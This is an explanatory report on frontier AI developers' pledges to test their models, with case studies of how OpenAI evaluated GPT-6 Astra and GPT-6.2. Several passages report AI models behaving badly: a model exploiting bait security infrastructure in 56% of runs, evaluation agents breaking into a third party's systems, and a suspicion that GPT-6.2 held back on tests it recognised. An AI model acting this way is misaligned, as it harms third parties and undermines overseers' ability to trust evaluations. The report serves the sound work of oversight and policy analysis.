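# Pledges by frontier AI developers to make capability and safety evaluations robust, and what they require in practice

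## What an evaluation pledge promises

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models write software, answer advanced questions in biology and chemistry, and find exploitable flaws in computer systems. Since 2023 these companies have made evaluation pledges, which are public promises about how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, who will do the testing, and what they will do about the results. Some pledges appear in documents that companies sign alongside governments, others in policies that a company writes for itself. Most are short and leave out the details of testing that their value depends on.

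### What the tests measure

An evaluation is a defined test of a model, consisting of a set of tasks, the setup in which the model attempts them, a scoring rule, and a report of the outcome. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which scientists wrote out laboratory procedures they had used, introduced realistic errors, described the failed result, and asked the model to find the error.

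Safeguard evaluations test whether the protections around a model can be bypassed. A tester might ask a shop's chatbot for another customer's address, get a refusal, and try again while posing as that customer's doctor. Testers of frontier models do this with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's refusals.

An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave when no user is pushing it toward harm. For example, a tester might ask an assistant to tidy a shared calendar with one entry locked against editing, then check whether the assistant leaves that entry alone or tries to get around the lock. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar but harsher test, in which OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and left the surrounding security infrastructure exposed as bait. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to exploit that infrastructure in 56% of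 runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

The terms for evaluations vary. *Best Practice* is a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. It uses "propensity evaluations" for tests of how a model is likely to behave. The methods for these tests are also the least settled. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives detailed advice on testing capabilities and safeguards, but a footnote leaves alignment for later work.

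It matters which kind of test a developer has run, because a refusal counts as a success in a safeguard evaluation but hides what the model can do in a capability evaluation. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%, but it had declined many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI treated this as the relevant score, although it is an upper bound, since the model might not have been able to answer every question it declined.

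### If-then commitments

Developers are reluctant to build strong safeguards against an ability that no model yet has, because such safeguards are expensive and get in the way of legitimate users. But waiting until the ability appears may be too late. Holden Karnofsky worked on this problem in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he described a compromise he called the if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are.

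Karnofsky's worked example concerns a novice who wants to build a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to do so, and fewer still also want to use it. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone with access to the model. Karnofsky therefore made this ability the "tripwire", more commonly called a capability threshold. He suggested it might be defined as giving a novice with a college education, $50,000 and six months a greater than 10% chance of success.

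Once a model crosses that line, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even keep it.

The appeal is partly political. People who expect dangerous models within a year or two can support the commitment because it would soon bring in real protections, and sceptics can support it because, if they are right, developers will have to do little more than run some tests.

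Much then depends on the test for X. A conclusive experiment would give novices basic equipment and the model, give a control group the same equipment without the model, and see who manages to produce a weapon, but nobody can run it. Most testers instead use something strictly easier, such as biology exam questions. A model that fails the exam is unlikely to be able to replace an expert in the laboratory, but passing is weaker evidence that it could. Karnofsky therefore proposed a buffer, with developers introducing the safeguards when tests suggest that a model is getting close to the threshold.

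Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its own policy, reported that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests. The company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, in part because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, called this uncertainty the "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and wrote that he had overestimated how much the world would learn about risk from capability evaluations.

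Anthropic had switched on its stronger safeguards in May 2025 anyway, as a precaution. So the if-then rule can lead the company that adopts it to act even when an evaluation result is uncertain. It has been much less effective at getting governments or competitors to act, because an uncertain result is a weak basis for asking them to.

### One model from training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its path there shows where the different tests fall.

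During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them snapshots). Testers can evaluate any of them, and OpenAI ran at least one of its biology tests on interim checkpoints. A score applies only to the checkpoint tested, because later training can add abilities or change behaviour.

The next test comes before the developer's own staff can use the model widely. OpenAI introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation for Astra, meaning that internal use could not begin until it was done. A period of restricted use followed before the model became more broadly available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI took these steps because a model with strong hacking skills could do damage from inside the company even without a malicious user. Agents running one of its hacking evaluations had recently broken into a third party's systems, in what the company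 calls the Hugging Face incident. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks to harden its infrastructure. According to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a comparable step, a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of its Claude Mythos Preview model as an agent.

Capability evaluations then determine which safeguards the model needs. A developer sets the rules for this in its safety framework, a published policy that links test results to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" thresholds. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world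 systems without human help.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke the security of both. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so. It then carried out the "then" half of an if-then commitment by delaying parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

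A model's score depends partly on the testers. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, retries and control logic. A model may finish a long task with a harness that saves progress and retries failed steps, but never finish it with a simpler one. Elicitation is the broader effort to get a model's best performance, through the harness, better prompts, extra training or more computing time. OpenAI tried several elicitation methods on Astra and still described its results as a lower bound on what the model might do.

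Developers also train a version of the model not to refuse, called a helpful-only model, to measure ability in areas where the public version would refuse to answer. The helpful-only model may not score higher than the ordinary one. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score, though both were below its provisional threshold of 0.60.

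Safeguard evaluations also precede release. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers release a model with a system card, a report on its tests and safeguards. OpenAI published Astra's system card on launch day and amended it on three dates that month, once to correct scores from a misconfigured health evaluation. System cards vary in how much they disclose, and NPR found that they can give little detail about how developers reached their results.

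### Seven questions to ask of a pledge

OpenAI recommends that a report on an outside evaluation state the claim being tested, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for misleading scores. This is a sound list for judging a measurement, but a pledge must also specify when the measurement happens, who is told about it and what changes as a result. Seven questions cover both the measurement and these additional terms.

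1. Which version of the model do the testers examine? Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so a jailbreak result for one need not hold for the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) therefore specifies which of them each test used.
2. What do they test for? "Safety" could mean hacking ability, resistance to jailbreaks or a tendency to ignore instructions.
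3. When do they test? An evaluation that ends after release can lead to a correction, but it cannot hold the model back.
4. How much effort do they put in? When the UK government's AI Security Institute gave models ten times the computing budget on a simulated network attack, performance rose by up to 59%.
5. Who does the testing, and with what access? Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house and gave outside testers versions with safety training, without it, or both.
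6. Who sees the result? It may go to the developer's managers, its board, a government or the public.
7. What must follow? A bad result might oblige the developer to delay the release, to add a safeguard, or only to write the result down.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In one sentence that leaves much unsettled, as reported in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company pledges to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.

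The sentence is most specific about who does the testing, which is someone outside the company. But the signatories did not define "independent" or set a level of access, so an evaluator who spends weeks inside the company's systems and an auditor who only reads policy documents would both qualify. The outsider tests whether the controls do what the company intends. An assessor could confirm that without querying a model, so the sentence does not fix a model version. It also sets no date, frequency or minimum effort.

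Neighbouring clauses fill some of the gaps. One commits the companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. A committee of each company's board is to receive the outside assessor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The clauses that The Tribune quotes do not require the companies to publish those reports or to fix problems by a deadline, and they would allow a company to release a model with a known problem still unfixed.

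## What developers have promised about testing since 2023

Since 2023, governments have obtained several joint promises about testing from AI companies, including the Joint Commitment of September 2026. Developers have also written more detailed promises into their own safety frameworks. All these promises are voluntary, so what a company has committed to do depends on the exact wording it agreed to.

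### Washington and Seoul, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies, set out in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. In the first, the companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They agreed to pay particular attention to whether a model could make biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain, help someone find and exploit software flaws, control physical systems, or copy itself. They also listed social harms such as discrimination.

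The details narrowed this promise considerably. The companies agreed to develop a testing regime for "all major public releases", but only for models more powerful overall than the best one they already had. This excluded models that a company used only among its own staff, and smaller models with one new dangerous skill. External testing had to draw on "independent domain experts", a requirement that a company could arguably meet by paying a few biologists to try out its chatbot for an afternoon.

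The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering the safety evaluations they had run. They could leave out results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. No company committed to a specific response if a red team found something alarming. The signatories acknowledged that evaluation was still "an open area of scientific inquiry", which may be why they promised to build a testing regime rather than to pass any particular test. They intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

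That November, after a summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government (2023) published a statement in which political and industry leaders recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced in Seoul in May 2024, went much further. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai from China, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, assess whether its models had crossed them, and lay out in advance how it would respond. A company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold, a consequence that the White House commitments had not attached to test results. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether its safeguards have brought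 the risk back under them.

The Seoul commitments let companies decide whether to test during training and whether to involve outsiders. Companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training", so a company that considers mid-training tests unnecessary can skip them without breaking its word. Risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", which covers existing results but does not require a company to commission new evaluations. In the last of the eight paragraphs, companies agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models, and a company could comply by announcing that no outsiders do.

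The signatories promised nothing about elicitation. A company could test a bare model without tools, record a low score, and truthfully report that the model was below the company's threshold. The signatories did promise to publish how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. In those cases they should still give the details to trusted bodies such as their home governments.

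### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

A June 2026 US executive order invited companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The Joint Commitment, three months later, dealt with the companies' own controls instead. President Trump and six companies (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed it, according to The Tribune.

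The accord's four "layers of controls and audits" are monitoring, an outside assessor, a board committee and an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

The monitoring covers models still in training, which the 2023 testing regime did not. Its layered structure is similar to the one banks use. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that financial institutions and public companies routinely use independent testing so that managers are not the only people judging their own controls.

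However, the accord has no technical standards for what an AI auditor must test, whereas a bank's auditor can rely on accounting standards. National Law Review adds that the accord does not identify who the auditors will be. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, counts the freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence as an advantage, because it avoids the usual problems of state licensing. But a company that writes its own controls and picks its own auditor can choose weak controls and a lenient auditor.

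Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way of enforcing it. The Cato Institute mentions that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish companies that break their public promises. The agency would have to show that a company had broken its promise, which could be difficult when the promise is to have controls "operating as intended" and the company decides what those controls are intended to do. The signatories accepted that it may later make sense to turn the four layers into law.

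The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.
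- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The White House listed SpaceX among the six companies where the September signatories had included xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division.

The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so there may be little to audit for the first few weeks. Stan observes that no deadline applies to the auditors' work. A board committee could therefore review compliance at a meeting on 31 January without any outside findings. The commitment to hold that meeting is also weaker than the others. In the White House statement quoted in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies only "will aim to" hold it.

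In the same statement, the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", whereas in September it was only to check whether a company's controls work. The new wording might mean that auditors would test the model itself, which would extend the pledge. But the White House published the statement as a summary on X, so the wording is at least as likely to be a loose paraphrase.

Press accounts differ on how firm the dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called them binding, while Stan described the pledges as still voluntary. The disagreement may make little practical difference, since LaCasse reported that it was unknown what, if anything, would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

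### Paris and Dumfries House

The strongest joint wording on outside testing comes from the Paris call of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. BetaKit noted that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign. Two of the six companies behind the Joint Commitment signed both agreements, which are voluntary.

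The signatories committed to comply with safety standards across a model's whole lifecycle, under the oversight of national authorities and with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". "Lifecycle" covers unreleased models, and "competent" raises the question of who is qualified to test. However, the commitment applies only to standards that a national authority has established or recognised, so a company has nothing to comply with where no authority has done so.

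According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers also committed to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate the models, set up ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. The pledge to make evaluation easier is weaker than a pledge to commission one. A developer could meet it by opening an application process for outside testers and waiting for applicants. The article does not specify how long testers would get or which version of the model they would see.

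Much of the rest commits policymakers, researchers and developers to future work. Together they are to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to hacking, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control over AI systems. They are also to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format in a public repository. A standard format would be useful because companies' results are currently hard to compare. But the signatories did not define "non-sensitive", and the most important results about weapons are also the ones a company can most easily call sensitive. The promise is also collective and has no deadline, so if the framework never appears, it will be hard to say who failed to deliver it.

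Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content of the call. But he argued in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that voluntary standards had not worked before and would not work now without regulators to follow up.

The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, are looser still. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped draft the ten principles, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). Two of them are that prudence at the technological frontier is common sense and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. The document calls for strict tests before companies deploy new models and for more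 investment in ways to detect, measure and limit risks, according to 24 Chasa's *Крал Чарлз III приветства приемането на 10 принципа за по-добро регулиране*, which cites the news agency AFP.

The principles call for strict tests without specifying who runs them or what counts as strict, and they include no reporting requirement, so an outsider has almost nothing to check. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains that they are meant to frame values and limits for judging future choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. It is unclear whether any company has signed them. LaCasse refers to the companies as signatories, but Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that they agreed to the principles and that none has formally signed them.

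### What the companies' own frameworks add

Company safety frameworks describe testing in far more detail than any joint pledge does. Companies revise these frameworks often, so each clause below includes the date of its version.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also covers some agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance what AI can do, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. This is broader than the 2023 trigger, which was public release. OpenAI aims for its tests to approximate the full ability an adversary could get out of the model. Its testers are to use the most capable settings, the best available harness, and a helpful-only version of the model.

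The clause on outside testing is much weaker. If OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing of dangerous capabilities, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". OpenAI also chooses the launch date, and a three-week evaluation is not feasible two weeks before a launch. It could therefore release a model that no outsider had tested and still comply with its framework.

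Anthropic used to have the most precise trigger for testing. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required a full assessment when a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. The policy also required a full assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had built up. Testers had to use models without safety training, since attackers might steal the weights or break the safeguards, and had to allow for the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have.

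Version 3.0, from February 2026, put more weight on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains what dangers its models pose and how well its safeguards deal with them. Anthropic promised to publish one every three to six months. A fixed schedule is harder to avoid than a capability trigger, because a company cannot postpone the report by classing its newest model as a minor update. In certain circumstances, outside experts must review the report with few or no redactions. However, they review Anthropic's reasoning, and can find it persuasive without running any tests on the model themselves.

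In May 2024, the first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version replaced these intervals with an intention to test the most powerful models regularly. Google DeepMind uses early-warning evaluations with an "alert threshold" set low enough that a model triggers it before reaching the dangerous level. This buffer, which Karnofsky recommended, works only if the next test comes before the model reaches the dangerous level, and testing "regularly" does not guarantee that.

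To elicit models' capabilities, Google DeepMind seeks to give them suitable harnesses and other aids, but it sets no minimum. In 2024 it said only that it would explore how to involve independent third parties. By 2025 it also aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Such notice would not help anyone find dangers the company had missed.

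Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic outcomes if Meta could not reduce the risk. To show that a model meets this threshold, testers must establish both that it would enable the outcome and that an attacker could not achieve the same outcome with other tools, including a competitor's model. As those tools improve, a model of a given ability becomes less likely to meet the threshold.

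xAI's policy of August 2025 had unusually concrete numbers. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, and had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Anyone with access to the model could check such figures. But a low answer rate is a safeguard result, which leaves open how much the model could help an attacker who got past its refusals, and a model that lies 49% of the time would pass the honesty test.

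### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a systematic comparison of twelve frameworks. They drew up 65 criteria from established practice in safety-critical industries and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The criteria for testing include how often a company evaluates its models, whether it gives reasons to think its elicitation matches what real attackers could do, and whether outsiders vet or repeat its tests.

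The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35% overall. The researchers calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best existing practice from these frameworks on every criterion. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another, but they would still miss almost half the marks.

Two of the gaps the researchers found almost everywhere directly affect evaluations. Companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate, so there is no firm standard to compare a test score against. They also generally did not specify the capability level at which they would pause development, so no result would clearly oblige them to stop.

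The rating measures what companies have written down, so a company could score well with a good policy that it ignores, or badly with a vague policy despite having excellent testers. Scores also depend on the choice of criteria. A developer that leaves out numerical risk estimates because it considers them unscientific at this stage would lose marks. Scoring the written text is still the right way to judge a pledge, since outsiders can hold a company only to what it has promised.

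The table below applies the seven questions to the joint pledges. The entries for Dumfries House rely on press accounts of the principles.

| Question | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 | Paris call, 2026 | Dumfries House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model? | New models stronger than the company's best; no version fixed | Frontier models; no version fixed | Not fixed | Frontier models; no version fixed | New models; no version fixed |
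| What do they test for? | Misuse, social harms, national security risks | Severe risks, with thresholds the company sets | Whether the company's controls work | Misuse, including hacking and weapons; loss of control | Not specified |
| When? | For major public releases | Before deployment; before and during training "as appropriate" | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for any test | Across the lifecycle; no dates | Before deployment |
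| How much effort? | Not set | Not set | Not set | Not set | "Strict" tests, undefined |
| Who tests, with what access? | Company and independent experts; access not set | Company; outsiders "as appropriate" | Internal team and an auditor the company chooses; access not set | Independent third parties; access not set | Not specified |
| Who sees the result? | The public, minus what is irresponsible to disclose | The public, with exceptions; more detail for governments | A committee of the company's board | The public, for "non-sensitive" findings | No reporting duty |
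| What must follow? | Nothing specified | No development or deployment if risk stays above the company's threshold | The company fixes problems; no deadline | Compliance with standards that authorities recognise | Nothing specified |

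## The case for testing led by developers, and how they test now

Most evaluation pledges let the developer decide who tests its model. Developers run most tests themselves and bring in outsiders for some. They have good practical reasons for this, and the assessments they published in autumn 2026 give a fair idea of how well it works.

### Why developers want to run the tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, set out the companies' position in a 2025 report on outside testing. It describes a two-stage process run by a developer's own staff. In the capability assessment, they check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, and staff judge in a mitigation assessment whether the safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model. Outsiders can contribute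 to both stages, but in the Forum's view they cannot replace the internal teams.

The people who built a model know how they trained it and have material that nobody else has. One of OpenAI's tests of AI research ability uses 41 bugs that came up in the company's own experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In another, the model has to write fast code for OpenAI's own hardware. An outside group could not have built either test without seeing some of the company's most closely guarded work.

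Developers can also test long before a release. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company could no longer rule out the Critical level of hacking ability in Astra after internal results from the previous few days. It released the model almost four weeks later. A tester with access only for the last two weeks before release would have found the problem after about half of that time had passed.

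Security is another argument for testing led by developers. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring, so every extra copy is a risk. OpenAI encrypts the checkpoints of GPT-6.2 Astra and limits who can open them. Test results can be dangerous too. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two leading pandemic scientists tried to get ideas for biological threats from a version of Astra without safeguards. The scientists worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group. Specific findings could lead readers to harmful ideas, so OpenAI published only the scientists' overall verdict, which was that the model was weak at providing such ideas.

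However, the Forum acknowledges that outsiders may be especially useful for tests involving classified information, where a company may lack both the data and the expertise. It worries more generally that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that no technical standards exist for it. Without them, two groups may test for the same ability in different ways and get results that can't be compared.

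### What developers want from outsiders

The Forum sees three possible jobs for outside testers. The first is confirmation, or checking the developer's own work. Outsiders might rerun a test of AI research skill on which the model scored just below the threshold, or examine whether a set of hacking puzzles measures the ability to carry out real attacks or only skill at puzzles. They might also read the developer's whole safety argument and look for weak steps, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

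All of these checks have limits. Someone who reviews only a test's design will not notice a bug in how the developer ran it. Someone who reviews documents learns how the developer designed the safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in use. Rerunning a test avoids both problems but takes a lot of time and computing power, and the outsider needs nearly the same version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules.

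In what the Forum calls robustness assessments, outsiders choose their own methods or try to break the safeguards. The remaining role, supplementation, is to provide the developer with specialists or extra staff, for example to design a test in a field where it has no experts. Outsiders in this role are more like contractors than a check on the developer.

The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far below any threshold, and that a model near or above one may also need robustness assessments. This would reserve scarce outside expertise for the models that need it most. But the developer's own tests determine how far below the threshold a model is. If those tests underestimate the model, the developer will also bring in fewer outsiders who might have caught the mistake.

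### Learning by doing

Supporters of testing led by developers generally accept that the methods are immature. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that companies should start with rough methods and improve them through use. He contrasted AI with nuclear power, where regulators can quantify risk because they study a limited set of events that could damage a reactor core and release radioactivity. A developer worried about biological weapons has to ask which weapons a model could help with, which people it could help, and by how much. When Karnofsky wrote, there were no past cases of such AI-assisted attacks to study. He thought that well-grounded answers might come only after dangerous models existed, and that mature risk management could take decades.

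Some people want to delay AI development until that work is done, while others want to delay regulation. Karnofsky thought both options looked worse given how long the wait could be. He preferred that companies develop safety policies as they develop products, by releasing an early version, seeing what goes wrong and revising it. He suggested that critics focus less on a policy's lack of rigour and more on how often the company revises it and whether the company lists open questions and eventually resolves them.

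This supports the case for developers, because they are best placed to change a test between models. But a company that is free to revise its policy can also weaken it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, reports that four leading developers had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own.

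### How OpenAI assessed Astra's hacking ability

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, which ended in the Critical rating for cybersecurity, went through both of the Forum's stages. The company considered two routes to serious harm. An attacker might use Astra to develop new exploits or run a complete attack on a hardened critical system, or the model itself might break into a system without authorisation while doing other work.

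OpenAI began with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. ExploitBench, the one on which Astra scored 100%, consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On each flaw, a model gets credit for up to 16 steps toward a working attack, from reaching the flawed code to being able to run any program on the target. If it completes the last step in any of five attempts, it gets full marks for that flaw.

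OpenAI built its test of newer flaws because it did not fully trust this score. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled one from the following year, and used that instead to take over the target.

In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The programs come from private developers, so the model cannot have seen solutions in training. With four attempts at each of the 262 tasks, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7%. For Sandbox Bench, OpenAI picked software similar to what it uses in its own systems and asked the models to break it. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. The results also gave OpenAI an idea of which of its own defences to strengthen.

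A model can do well on benchmarks and still fail against a well-defended product, so OpenAI's security experts tested Astra on real ones. They gave it a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it assign parts of the task to up to 64 additional AI agents, called subagents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI did not allow them to offer ideas. In most research of this kind a person steers the model, whereas the Critical threshold concerns attacks a model can carry out without such help.

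After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that their build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. It broke the security of the operating system within 12 hours.

OpenAI also brought in Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. On Irregular's test of attacks on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra exploited previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

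The Critical rating would have been hard to justify on Irregular's results alone. Those results do not contradict OpenAI's, since the targets differed and the computing budgets may have as well. But OpenAI could run dozens of subagents for more than a day, and could try again after noticing that it had used the wrong browser build. It found an ability that Irregular did not. This is strong evidence for letting developers lead testing. The rating still required some judgement, because the threshold is about attacks on many well-protected systems and OpenAI gave details of only two.

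The mitigation assessment came next. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks and added a monitoring system that checks the model's reasoning and actions in real time and intervenes if it detects severe misbehaviour. OpenAI announced two days before the launch that only a group of testers would get access to advanced cybersecurity work at first.

OpenAI staff described the safeguards in an internal report, which the company's Safety Advisory Group used to make a recommendation. The company's leaders then decided the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary without the details that might help an attacker. The leaders can override the advisory group, and the Future of Life Institute has recommended removing that power.

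### GPT-6.2

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes separate biology tests for the High threshold, which is about a novice trying to produce a known pathogen, and the Critical threshold, which is about an expert trying to produce a new one.

Some of OpenAI's biology tests are question sets. Those in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life sciences model, include questions on laboratory protocols, virology troubleshooting, and general knowledge of biological risks. Others ask the model to predict the outcome of an experiment.

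For GPT-6.2, OpenAI added some more exploratory tests, which Turner describes. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment will support it. Seven academics supplied 21 results they had not yet shared publicly, so the model could not have memorised them. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent new methods for prediction tasks in biology, and it receives separate scores for accuracy and novelty.

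An outside group, Sequitur Research, also used a simulation to test how much laboratory work the model could do unaided. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on its results, a job that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on this test would cause concern, so the result cannot yet trigger any action by itself.

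The blogger thezvi reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the newer model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on the High-level biology tests and slightly higher on the Critical-level ones, but Sequitur found large improvements. The blogger suspected that the model had recognised some of the tests and held back. OpenAI kept the biology rating at High and began preparing for Critical by analysing four scenarios in detail.

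OpenAI did raise its rating for AI research, which it calls AI self-improvement. In September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 78% on the debugging test, still below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High. In November, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, the first model it had released with that rating. The other tests of AI research include shortening the time it takes to train a small language model and improving an existing model within a fixed budget.

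A model with this ability could corrupt the research that later safety decisions depend on, for instance by altering test results. OpenAI responded by monitoring more for misaligned behaviour and strengthening containment during internal training and evaluation.

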